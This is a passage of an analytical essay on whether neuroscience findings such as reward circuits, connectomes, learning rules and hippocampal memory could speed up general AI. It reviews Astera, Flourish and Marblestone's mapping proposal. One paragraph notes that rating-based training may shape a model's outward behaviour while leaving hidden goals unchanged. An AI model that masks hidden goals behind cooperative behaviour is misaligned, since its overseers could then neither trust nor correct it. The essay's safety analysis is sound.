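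Marblestone himself gives the main reason to doubt that AI needs these signals. Babies have to learn to make eye contact before they can learn much from other people, but language models learned language without it. He thinks developers could probably build very powerful systems with few of the brain's rewards, especially if they started from a pre-trained language model. Like Byrnes, he concludes that the main reason to study the drives is alignment.

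Even so, this isn't enough to call all reward research safe. Pre-training may replace the signals that get a baby started, but not a signal of whether a long project is going well. When a language model solves a maths problem in training, the software typically reinforces every step that led to the answer, including the useless ones. This works less well if the answer takes years to arrive. Brains seem to learn from changes in the reward they expect, a method engineers have known for decades. A neuroscientist who discovered a richer set of intermediate rewards might help an AI system learn from a company's first month instead of waiting for its tenth year.

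The capability risk therefore depends on which reward is used. A circuit for sympathy probably wouldn't make a machine much more capable, but a circuit that identifies what is worth learning might. Researchers could test this by training two identical networks on the same experience, adding the proposed reward to only one, and comparing how quickly they learn unrelated skills.

### The case for mapping drives

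In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Andrew Payne argue that AI companies need better rewards to make their models safe. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This shapes how a model behaves outwardly but may leave its hidden goals unchanged, much as a sociopath can learn to act cooperatively without caring about anyone. Mammals have several reward systems deep in the brain, sometimes competing, that encourage bonding, parenting and play. Marblestone and Payne hope that a map of these circuits would give AI developers a reference design.

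Mammals are a flawed model, though. An animal devoted to its family may attack strangers, and people with normal social instincts have fought wars. Human social drives may also differ from those of other mammals, which would limit what researchers could learn about compassion from mice. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

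### What wiring maps have delivered

Researchers usually make a connectome, or wiring diagram, by cutting brain tissue into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and imaging them with an electron microscope. AI software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first complete connectome, of a roundworm with about 300 neurons, took a decade. In 2021, researchers reported the connectomes of eight more worms after two years' work, according to Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*. A connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024.

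Researchers have mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. The MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the mouse brain. The map contains more than 500 million connections, and the project also recorded the activity of over 70,000 neurons in the same tissue. Another group mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the whole brain, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

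Byrnes thinks that further maps of the cortex would reveal little about how it learns. If the cortex learns from scratch, most of its detailed wiring results from learning, like the weights of a trained network. Patel similarly notes that researchers can read every weight in a language model but know its learning rule only because they wrote it. But much of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem is innate, so a map of those regions should show which signals trigger a drive and what the drive affects.

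This distinction is useful but not absolute. Marblestone expects a connectome to help researchers choose between theories of learning, because each theory requires certain connections. For example, some versions of predictive coding need backward connections that match the forward ones, and a detailed map could show whether they exist. A map that also included neural activity, or a comparison of brains before and after learning, would reveal more. Mapping the cortex is less risky than directly discovering its learning rule, but the maps could help someone discover that rule.

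The maps may also be least complete where Byrnes most wants them. Jain and Lichtman note that chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit works without visibly changing its wiring. The hypothalamus relies heavily on chemical signals, so a map of its drives would need to show which neurons release and detect those signals. Newer methods may help, because researchers can now make tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its connections, while also labeling particular molecules.

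Jain and Lichtman expect connectomes to inspire AI systems that need less data and energy, but they give no example of an AI algorithm that came from one. So far, AI has helped connectomics, by tracing neurons, far more than connectomics has helped AI. Even forty years after the connectome of the worm C. elegans appeared, scientists still lack a full account of how its genes, wiring and behaviour fit together.

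### Plans to map whole brains

Marblestone and Payne want the US Congress to spend $150 million over five years on complete connectomes of five small mammals. They chose animals with different social lives: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which bonds with a single mate), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in a highly cooperative colony). Circuits that all five share might support social behaviour in general, while differences between them might explain why voles stay with their mates.

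The project would release a pilot map in its first year and a complete male mouse by the end of its second. It would label the reward circuits in the third year, add the other species in the fourth, and invite alignment researchers to search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour. About $50 million would pay for equipment, and the rest would cover operating costs. Payne leads E11 Bio, a non-profit that is developing cheaper mapping methods, and Marblestone runs the organisation behind it, so both have a stake in the technology they recommend.

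The budget for brain wiring maps depends on a steep fall in costs. Marblestone told Patel that a report for the Wellcome Trust had estimated the cost of the first mouse connectome at several billion dollars, and that E11 aims for the low tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so at $30 million per mouse, mapping a human brain would cost about $30 billion. He would rather map only the human steering subsystem, which is less than a tenth of the brain. He also concedes that none of this will matter much if AI transforms the world within a few years.

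The plan doesn't fully follow Byrnes's distinction. It would map each animal's entire brain, including the cortex, and publish everything in a viewer that any AI company could use. It also advertises benefits for brain-inspired AI engineering and energy-efficient chips. A project like this could reduce its capability risk by mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first and waiting before releasing detailed data on the cortex. The wait would hinder neuroscientists who study autism or schizophrenia, because they need maps of the cortex too.

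### Would brain emulation reveal the algorithm first?

Some people have the more ambitious goal of using connectomes to build whole brain emulations, computer programs that would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person does. The idea is attractive because an emulation of a kind person should also be kind, with human drives and familiar abilities. Many emulations could then run at high speed and work on AI alignment.

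Byrnes would like this option to exist, but he has long doubted that emulation could come before other kinds of general AI. Simulating every molecule in a brain is hopeless, so researchers would need to know which details matter, and they could learn that only by understanding what each part of the brain does. By then, they would know enough to build a brain-like AI without copying anyone's brain. A complete human connectome would improve the odds. If researchers already had one when they worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might arrive at about the same time as brain-like AI, or a little earlier if they kept their work secret.

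Critics of emulation research argue that it would do harm long before it succeeded, because it would produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how neurons change over several hours or a working copy of a small patch of cortex. An AI company could use these without a complete emulation. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge by training the program until it performed well. That would make it more capable without making it more human, which would undermine the reason for copying a brain.

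Supporters could try to avoid this by working in secret or by copying the brain without studying its algorithms. Secrecy would be hard in a project that needed many specialists for many years. Copying without understanding would be even harder, as work on the worm suggests. An emulation that reproduced only the brain's fast electrical signals might not reveal how neurons learn, but it couldn't form lasting memories or new ideas, and it would stop resembling the person within minutes.

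The critics have the stronger argument about emulating the cortex. A program can't stand in for a person over months unless it learns as a person does, so its builders would have to reproduce the cortex's learning rule, whether or not they understood it. The critics' argument is much weaker against mapping alone, and some of them accept that connectomics could be an exception. A research group can map the hypothalamus and publish the circuits for parenting and aggression without going further. Flourish, by contrast, wants to collect data that would help it discover the brain's core algorithm.

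## Astera and Flourish: two funded searches for the brain's algorithms

Flourish is a private company, and its closest counterpart is the Astera Institute, a non-profit in Emeryville, California. Both employ neuroscientists and AI engineers side by side, so an engineer could test a new finding the same week it is made. This should shorten the delay that Zador and colleagues blamed on the separation of the two fields.

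### Astera's money and people

Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune from the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, founded Astera in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou. In December, Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how the primate brain represents faces. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, published the following February, McCaleb (2026) promised more than $1 billion for AI research over the next decade. Dileep George, who leads the AI research, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier helped Hawkins develop Hierarchical Temporal Memory at Numenta. The neuroscience money is in addition to the $1 billion, according to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article.

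McCaleb justifies the spending by arguing that companies are concentrating on transformers and may get stuck. Because transformers keep improving, nobody has much reason to try a design that would start out worse but end up better.

Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists six kinds of problem for George's team:

- how an agent keeps learning as its surroundings change
- how it works out which actions earned a reward when rewards are rare
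- how higher-level planning arises
- which structures a system needs for advanced reasoning, such as reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- how to learn a model of the world that has hidden causes at several levels
- what the neocortex can teach engineers about flexible planning and learning from little data

Several of these are familiar gaps between today's models and general AI. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who came from DeepMind with George, is especially interested in the fifth. In a model with several levels, one level might represent a journey across town and another the next turn, so the system could plan the journey without first working out every turn. If George's team succeeds, its findings will carry a high capability risk.

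Astera measures its progress on tasks that people still do much better than leading AI systems. This keeps the team from reinventing what language models can already do, but there are fewer and fewer such tasks. ARC-AGI-1 was one until large models scored 98% on it. A team could spend years on a problem and then find that a larger transformer had already solved it.

### Reading and writing the brain's code

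Tsao's programme starts from the hypothesis that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words. Her team plans to record large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, then work out the units and rules from the recordings. It will then try to write patterns into the brain to test whether they produce the predicted experience.

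In the first experiments, mice with small brain implants will perform simple tasks, such as finding their way through a maze. The researchers want to build a library that matches patterns of brain activity with perceptions and actions, and later to work with monkeys and people. They also hope to give an animal directions for a maze it has never seen. Astera's job advertisement *Research Scientist, All-Optical Working Memory* describes a related project in which researchers would use light to read and change what a mouse is holding in memory, one cell at a time.

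Writing activity into the brain is a much stronger test of whether researchers understand the neural code than recording it. A pattern that appears whenever a mouse turns left might represent the turn, the sight of the corner or the expectation of food. If researchers can write in a combination of two patterns that never occurred together and correctly predict what the mouse does next, they probably understand the code.

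It is less clear how much this would help an AI developer. A code for objects is mostly a finding about what the brain represents, not how it learns, and artificial networks already develop their own codes during training. By September 2026, Astera's *Neuro* listed consciousness as the programme's main subject and engineering it as the eventual goal. That is further from AI companies' concerns than George's list is. However, Tsao's team also wants to know how the brain's model of the self acquires motivations, which would be relevant to what a machine tries to do.

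Both halves of Astera are still hiring. George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. In the job advertisement *Chief Operations Officer (COO)*, Astera sets a target of 50 to 100 recruits for the neuroscience programme over two to three years and seeks someone to set up a primate laboratory. Astera has described its experiments in detail, but mostly as plans.

### What Vicarious delivered

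The best evidence that George's approach can produce working AI comes from Vicarious, the company he co-founded after Numenta. Vicarious built brain-inspired vision software that broke text-based CAPTCHAs, the pictures of distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. The pictures are hard for software to read because the bent letters run into each other, so a program has to work out where each letter ends while it is still working out which letter it is.

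McCaleb says the software did this with "human-like data efficiency", though he gives no figures. Even if he is right, letters are a favourable case, because built-in assumptions about shape can replace many examples, as they did for Monty. The CAPTCHA work therefore supports the claim that ideas from the brain can reduce the data needed for vision, but it offers little evidence about planning or judgement.

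Vicarious later supplied AI-powered robots to industry as a service. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then bought it to speed up its work on robotics and general AI, according to Astera's *Leadership*. George moved to DeepMind, also part of Alphabet, where he worked on agents with memory and planning. The leading models of 2026 are still transformers, so buying a brain-inspired company did not by itself change Alphabet's direction.

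George now thinks philanthropy suits the work better, because start-ups have to worry about "the next fundraise and the next demo". He is recruiting for a non-profit, so he has an obvious interest in saying this, but he has also run the kind of company he is criticising.

### Flourish and the core algorithm

Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded Flourish in 2025. Reardon led the development of Internet Explorer at Microsoft and later trained as a neuroscientist. He also co-founded CTRL-Labs, which Meta bought in 2019 and whose technology lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures. Williams was an executive at Amazon. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Flourish raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in June 2026.

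About a fifth of the money came from Bezos, the founder of Amazon. He invested his first $50 million after a short Zoom presentation, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026). The other investors include Alphabet's venture arm GV and Lux Capital. Reardon is a venture partner at Lux, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). The funding shows confidence in the founders more than in any finding, since Flourish acknowledged in June that it had no results to show.

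Flourish is looking for what *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* calls the fundamental algorithm of thought. The company expects to find it by studying cortical columns, and is equipping a laboratory with electron microscopes to do so. This approach assumes two disputed ideas, that the cortex runs one procedure throughout and that the column is the right place to look for it. If only the first is true, the microscopes could still be useful, because they would record the connections between neurons whether or not they formed columns.

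The company wants to build a "synthetic brain" that runs on 50 watts or less. It estimates that a single server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain. If a brain uses 20 watts, the chip uses 600, which is 12 times the company's target. The comparison is rough, because a large model may need several chips to run, but those chips can serve many users at once.

The target matters for risk as well as electricity bills. If Flourish built a system with the abilities of a person and met its target, a data centre with 100 megawatts for computing could run two million copies. A discovery that saved this much energy would affect how many general AIs there were, even if it didn't make the first one arrive sooner.

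SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, a Ukrainian summary of the Wired article, gives seven to ten years for a full counterpart of the human brain. The estimates may be of different things, since a company could discover the algorithm well before it built a working brain. Both are little more than hopes, and Byrnes would not rule out a century.

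Flourish plans to start by selling a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, which would let a model learn while people use it and avoid expensive retraining. The company also wants to cut the data needed for training. Reardon and Williams are talking to a chipmaker about putting the technology in phones and other consumer devices. A 50-watt system would drain a phone's roughly 15-watt-hour battery in under 20 minutes, so the first products will presumably be much smaller models.

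The memory system might not depend on the columns. Its designers could start from the published theory of complementary learning systems, so Flourish could succeed commercially without discovering anything new about the brain.

### Could wiring alone be useful?

Flourish draws on connectomics, so its prospects depend partly on whether a map of the brain's wiring can help engineers. РБК-Україна reports that the fruit fly's network was ten times as efficient as a transformer, but that figure means little unless we know the task and how efficiency was measured.

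A more careful test came in October 2026 from a Korean university unconnected with Flourish. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) used the connectome of one male fruit fly as the fixed layout of an artificial network. Training could change the strength of each connection but not which neurons it joined. In the comparison networks, each neuron had the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but different partners.

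The fly's layout averaged 92.8% correct on addition problems it had not been trained on, against 67.9% for the rewired networks. Another test used a vocabulary of 100 words and required the network to match two scenes, one with the order reversed, to the right descriptions. The fly's layout scored 61.6% and the rewired networks 44.2%. When the researchers shuffled the sensory features on part of this test, the score fell from 60.9% to 19.3%, so the network was using the scenes rather than guessing from the words alone.

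HRM's publicity lacked a controlled comparison like this one, which is good evidence that the pattern of a fly's wiring helps with tasks flies don't perform. But a randomly rewired network is a weak baseline. An engineer would want to know whether the fly's layout beats a well-designed network of the same size, and whether the advantage holds on problems harder than small sums. The result also may not apply well to the cortical columns that interest Flourish, if Byrnes is right that learning produces most of the cortex's detailed wiring.

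### Small budgets by industry standards

Astera's two commitments come to about $160 million a year. Flourish would spend $100 million a year if it spread its money over the five years in which it hopes for a breakthrough. Together that is $260 million, about 0.13% of the $200 billion that industry spends on AI each year by a low estimate, so neither organisation could win by training larger models than its rivals.

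These sums are large for neuroscience. Astera's budget for Tsao's programme alone is four times what Marblestone and Payne requested for mapping the brains of five mammals. Experiments on mice don't require a data centre, and the search for an algorithm could succeed on a budget that would be tiny for an AI company. Exploiting the algorithm would be expensive, and the companies with the most chips would be best placed to do it. Small budgets therefore limit what Astera and Flourish can build much more than how far their findings could accelerate AI.

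### Would the result be easier to align?

McCaleb writes that brain-inspired systems could be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". This could mean that a machine would divide the world into the same objects and concepts as a person, which would make its reasoning easier to follow, or that it would have the same goals as people. Astera's research could plausibly lead to the first. If Tsao learns to read the brain's code, the same methods might work on a machine that uses a similar code. That possibility is a better reason for optimism than a general hope that brain-like systems will be familiar.

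But an agent can understand someone's thoughts without being kind. George's six problems include how an agent connects rewards with actions, but none is about where sympathy or guilt comes from. The programme's question about motivation comes closest to that. Astera's AI team is working on learning first, which is the reverse of the order Byrnes wants.

Astera's *AI Safety* makes a more modest claim, suggesting that finding out whether a particular brain-like design is "significantly more or less risky" could steer developers towards safer ones. Astera thus allows that brain-like AI may be more dangerous, although the people giving that warning would already have learned how to build it. Astera also funds Simplex, a group whose work would be useful whichever design developers adopt. Simplex studies how networks organise information internally and is building tools to examine leading models.

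Flourish has talked mainly about energy and continual learning. Neither makes a system safer by itself, and a model that keeps learning on millions of private devices would be especially hard to supervise.

### Who would get the finding

The open-science policy that Astera (2025) released in December requires researchers to publish code, data and other outputs as soon as they are ready for reuse, under licences that let anyone build on them. Researchers may not use Astera's time or money to write journal articles. Journ ​al review can take months, which sometimes gives people time to think about the consequences, although nobody intended it as a safety measure. Continuous publication removes that delay, so several harmless-looking pieces could be public before anyone noticed that together they made a powerful learning algorithm.

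With an open release, safety researchers would at least see the algorithm at the same time as the AI companies. Flourish could keep a discovery to itself, which would slow its spread, but its investors will expect products. Selling a device that learned from a few examples would show competitors that such learning was possible, and they could hire away the people who built it or take it apart.

A larger company might also buy Flourish. Reardon and George have each sold a neuroscience-inspired company to a technology giant, and Alphabet's venture arm has invested in Flourish. An acquisition could transfer a secret algorithm from a group of a few dozen people to a company with enough chips to use it at full scale, without the public learning that it existed.

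Astera's non-profit status removes the need to satisfy investors but concentrates authority in McCaleb, who provides the money and is also chief executive of the neuroscience and AI divisions. In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, founders McCaleb and Chou (2026) describe divisions that run much like start-ups, under leaders with power over technical decisions. This would let Astera change course quickly if it found something alarming and those leaders agreed.

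### No rule for a dangerous discovery

Astera says it continually assesses potential harms and considers the implications before it releases code or results. This statement of intent doesn't specify what kind of finding would be too dangerous to publish, who would decide, or how long Astera would hold it back. Flourish doesn't appear to have published any rule on the subject.

Astera allows exceptions to its open-science policy for data that may need "a more closed approach" for reasons of privacy or security. It tells researchers to discuss their case with Prachee Avasthi, its head of open science. A learning algorithm that could speed up general AI might count as a security concern, though the policy doesn't mention AI capabilities.

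A researcher who disagreed with the outcome would have few options, because Astera owns everything its staff produce, including unfinished work they leave behind when they resign. It promises to publish that work "appropriately".

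## Which discovery would speed up AI most

Astera and Flourish both assume that a discovery about the brain could change the course of AI. Supporters of NeuroAI think this has happened many times already. In their October 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues claim that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience", and trace each one to a specific finding that engineers turned into an algorithm. If they are right, the next such finding could bring general AI much closer, but if engineers mostly developed these advances on their own, a typical finding about the brain will make little difference.

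### What AI owes to the brain

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) examined two of the best-known examples and concluded that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

His first example is the convolutional network, which came to dominate image recognition. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in particular places. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network based on their work, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a practical version that read handwritten digits.

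A convolutional network checks for the same small pattern all over an image, so the neurons that check for it can share one set of weights. If an image is 100 by 100 pixels and each neuron covers a 5 by 5 square, the square fits in 96 × 96 = 9,216 positions. Sharing weights reduces the number of weights the network has to learn from 230,400 (25 for each position) to 25.

Neuroscience gave engineers the general layout of these networks, but this saving, which was of great practical importance, came from an assumption that was biologically wrong. Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats that neurons differ in the size and shape of the area they respond to, with some areas more than twice as wide as others. Gershman points out that Fukushima's assumption of identical neurons contradicted their data from the start. ImageNet experiments support him. Bartunov and colleagues banned shared weights because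 a brain couldn't have them, and even networks trained with backpropagation then did badly.

The case for attention is weaker. Zador and colleagues say that attention in AI draws on a principle of the cortex: a brain must direct its limited resources to whatever is relevant. Lindsay defines attention in much the same way in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (2020), but she warns that how biological attention relates to the version in artificial networks isn't always clear. When an animal expects something to appear in one place, the neurons that cover that place typically fire 20 to 30% more. People who attend to one place also do worse at judging things that appear elsewhere.

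A standard transformer doesn't save effort like this. It compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons every time the model applies attention. The result gives more weight to the relevant tokens, but the computer has to make every comparison to find out which they are. So Whittington and colleagues seem closer to the truth when they remark that engineers developed the transformer without the brain in mind.

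### Algorithms that came before the brain data

Gershman's other example is reinforcement learning, and in particular temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. It lets a system learn from changes in what it expects, without waiting for the final outcome:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the system expects from its current situation, $r$ is the reward it receives next, and $V(s')$ is the total it expects from the next situation. The number $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the system learns. The error $\delta$ is positive when things turn out better than expected.

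Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a drop of juice with a value of 1 always follows, and $\gamma$ is 1. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. After enough practice, the light has a value of 1. The juice now produces an error of $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, while the unexpected light produces an error of $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

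Dopamine neurons behave much like Sutton's algorithm. They fire when an animal receives unexpected juice. Once the animal has learned that a light predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead, and they fall briefly silent if the juice doesn't come. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the similarity in a 1997 paper, nine years after Sutton published the algorithm.

Sutton and Barto were very interested in how animals learn. They published models of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the 1990 model used temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto would probably have found the algorithm in 1981. Instead, they first had to clarify the engineering problem. This is good evidence that the data weren't enough, but it doesn't prove they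 were unimportant. Without an interest in animals, Sutton and Barto might never have worked on the problem.

Distributional reinforcement learning also appeared in AI before researchers found signs of it in the brain. AI researchers developed it in 2017 to make a system learn the range of rewards an action might bring. If an action brings either 0 or 10 with equal probability, an ordinary system learns to expect 5, while a distributional one learns that both outcomes are possible. Dabney and colleagues (2020) knew what to look for in the brain because of this work, and they reported signs of it in mice in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*. Some dopamine neurons responded as if the expected reward were large, and others as if it were small.

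Gershman thinks that neuroscientists usually need a theory before they can find a principle in their recordings, and that these theories have mostly come from other fields. For example, statistical physics inspired models of memory like Hopfield's. If he is right, collecting more brain data won't by itself reveal a new algorithm.

For brevity, he leaves out the neural network itself, which may be neuroscience's best claim to have helped AI. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt turned the idea into a machine that learned in the late 1950s. Today's AI is hard to imagine without their work. The idea took more than fifty years to succeed because it needed far more data and computing power than anyone had at the time. A neuroscientist in 1943 couldn't have guessed how much it would matter to AI.

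Brain research can also help by confirming an idea engineers already have. When several algorithms do about equally well on benchmarks, evidence that the brain uses one of them is a reason to try it first. Asterisk credits the dopamine research with putting reinforcement learning on firmer ground. Such confirmation saves engineers some time on the alternatives, though probably much less than a new algorithm would.

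Judging by the record, brain findings seldom become AI methods directly. That record consists of famous cases, which people remember because the AI worked. Thousands of other brain findings led to nothing in AI, so any particular one is unlikely to transfer.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton later made a broader argument that has persuaded many AI researchers to pay less attention to the brain. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviews seventy years of AI and argues that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, while computing keeps getting cheaper.

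He gives chess as an example. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened with the board game Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, engineers built systems around facts about words, the sounds of speech and the human vocal tract, but these systems lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation.

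If this pattern continues, AI companies will overcome their models' weaknesses with more chips and more training, and a discovery about the brain will give a brief advantage at best. For example, HRM's brain-inspired design attracted attention by scoring 40% on ARC-AGI-1, but about a year later large language models had more than doubled that score.

Gershman adds that engineers usually have more convenient methods than the brain's, as long as they can afford the electricity. When Harvard set up an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computing power to the wattage of a light bulb if the goal was really brain-inspired AI, but the directors didn't take up the suggestion.

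But the lesson applies much better to some brain findings than to others. Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as simple ways of thinking about space and objects. Monty has both built in, so he would presumably expect it to fall behind. He does want engineers to build in methods that can make discoveries for themselves, which would include a learning rule or a procedure for absorbing new memories without losing old ones. Some built-in rewards fit his advice better than others, since curiosity is useful almost anywhere, while a detector for hands is the kind of detail he warns against.

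Sutton's argument also depends on computation replacing whatever is missing. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself, but it has to wait ten years to find out how a real company will be doing in ten years. If AI is held back by a lack of this kind of experience, cheaper chips will help less than they did with games.

Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that studying the brain could help engineers decide where to search for general AI. There are a vast number of possible designs for an AI system, probably very few of which would produce general intelligence, and the human brain is the only proof that any design can. This argument was more persuasive in 2017, before large language models became another promising approach. It would become more persuasive again if those models fell short of general AI.

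### Comparing the candidates

A discovery can't bring general AI much closer unless it removes a limitation of today's systems. It will also have more effect if it can be implemented on existing chips, if developers can add it to existing models, and if AI researchers wouldn't soon have found it anyway.

Raw computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Byrnes estimates in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip, and almost certainly has less memory than a thousand of them. If so, a company that knew the brain's algorithms would already own enough hardware. But a particular algorithm may still run poorly on those chips. Predictive-coding networks, for example, are slow to train.

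| Discovery | Removes a present limit? | Runs on existing chips? | Fits existing models? | How soon would AI researchers find it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | For robots, but not for intellectual work | Yes | As a separate controller | They already find much of it by trial and error |
| Cortical columns | Perhaps forgetting, but so far only with objects | Yes | No, it needs a new kind of system | Late, because few are looking |
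| Learning rule | Only if it beats backpropagation | Known candidates run slowly | Probably, with retraining | Unclear, possibly years |
| Hippocampal memory | Yes, learning after deployment | Yes | Yes | Soon, because many companies are looking |
| Sample efficiency | Yes, where experience is scarce | Yes, for the methods tried so far | Depends on the method | Gradually, through many small improvements |
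| Reward circuits | Perhaps, for long projects | Yes | Yes, in post-training | Soon for useful rewards, later for social ones |

Sample efficiency overlaps with the other candidates, because a better learning rule or better rewards would also reduce the experience a system needs. In the table, it covers whatever else lets people learn from little experience, such as useful inherited structure.

No candidate discovery does well on every test. A memory procedure would meet an obvious need and be easy to install, but for the same reasons many companies are already trying to invent one. The discoveries that companies would be slowest to make, such as a working theory of the cortical column, would also be the hardest for them to use.

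Marblestone would probably rate reward circuits higher than the table does, because he thinks AI researchers have largely mastered learning rules and have more left to discover about rewards. But he also doubts that AI needs most of the brain's rewards, which makes reward circuits less valuable for speeding up AI.

### An illustrative estimate

It is possible to combine these considerations in a rough calculation:

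$$\text{expected acceleration} = p \times L$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a finding transfers to AI and works, and $L$ is the lead, the number of months by which the finding comes before independent discovery. The formula assumes that this particular advance is what general AI lacks. If something else is holding general AI up, the lead speeds it up less. For example, a company could learn ten years early how mice control their paws without bringing general AI any closer.

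In a hypothetical example, a new learning rule from the cortex might have a 10% chance of transferring to AI, because no brain-derived rule has yet clearly beaten backpropagation on a large task, but would give a lead of 24 months if it did. A method for consolidating memories might have a 50% chance, because it could attach to existing models, but would give a lead of only 3 months. The expected acceleration would be 2.4 months for the rule and 1.5 months for the memory method.

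All these numbers are invented, and changing any one of them can reverse the order.

| Assumption | Learning rule | Memory method |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 10% × 24 = 2.4 months | 50% × 3 = 1.5 months |
| Backpropagation is nearly as good as the brain's rule | 5% × 24 = 1.2 months | 50% × 3 = 1.5 months |
| AI researchers would find the rule in a year | 10% × 12 = 1.2 months | 50% × 3 = 1.5 months |
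| Companies would take a year to find the memory method | 10% × 24 = 2.4 months | 50% × 12 = 6.0 months |

Under the first guess, the rule comes out ahead if its chance of transferring is above 6.25%. Nobody can estimate such a chance well enough to tell 5% from 10%, so small differences in the results aren't meaningful. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about a discovery have to say whether they disagree about its chance of working or about how soon others would have found it.

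An average can also mislead about risk. The learning rule's average of 2.4 months comes from a 90% chance of no effect and a 10% chance of losing two years. If Amodei is right that a year or two of extra alignment research could greatly reduce the danger from AI, losing two years at once could be far more than eight times as bad as losing three months. Someone worried about safety should therefore give extra weight to discoveries with long leads.

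### Will today's models be enough?

Both the chances and the leads depend on whether today's language models can develop into general AI. Byrnes has doubted this for years. In 2023 he called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning someone who expects large language models to level off before they can transform the world. In June 2026 he added that he basically stood by what he had written but regretted the word "plateau". He now says language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that are essential.

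He compares them to chess programs. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but no chess program is going to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, chess programs would stay at 50% no matter how good they got at chess.

Byrnes's claim is hard to test. Rising benchmark scores don't refute it unless the benchmarks measure the abilities he has in mind, and he avoids explaining his reasons publicly because he fears they could help someone build a more dangerous system. He did give one reason in a discussion of the 2023 post, where he said he thought a dangerously capable AI would need reinforcement learning at its core, as in the brain, and that training on human ratings was only a finishing step.

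AI companies have since moved in the direction he described, using much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. This makes his argument less reassuring, because language models may be acquiring what he thought they lacked. He could reply that they still start by imitating text and stop learning when training ends.

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Language models now solve open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a general levelling-off. But Fellous and colleagues say in the longer report from the National Science Foundation workshop that attempts to make language models learn continually still damage their original training. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can run a project for years without help. Showing this would be the best evidence against Byrnes, and until then both outcomes remain plausible.

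Some investors are preparing for the possibility that he is right. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by Transformer, describes researchers working on alternatives such as world models, which learn to predict how the world will respond, and pure reinforcement learning. Their work reduces the estimated lead from a brain discovery, because neuroscientists wouldn't be the only people with alternatives if present methods failed.

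A replacement might also resemble what companies already have. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI designs to an evolutionary tree that runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to the transformer in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The essay argues that general AI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, even if other parts of it are new. If so, a discovery that got AI past a plateau might require only a new branch of the tree, and companies could reuse much of their equipment and software.

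### Two rankings

The ranking of the candidates depends on whether today's models will lead to general AI or, as Byrnes expects, fall short of it.

| Rank | If current models continue | If current models plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hippocampal memory | Learning rule |
| 2 | Reward circuits | Hippocampal memory |
| 3 | Sample efficiency | Cortical columns |
| 4 | Learning rule | Reward circuits |
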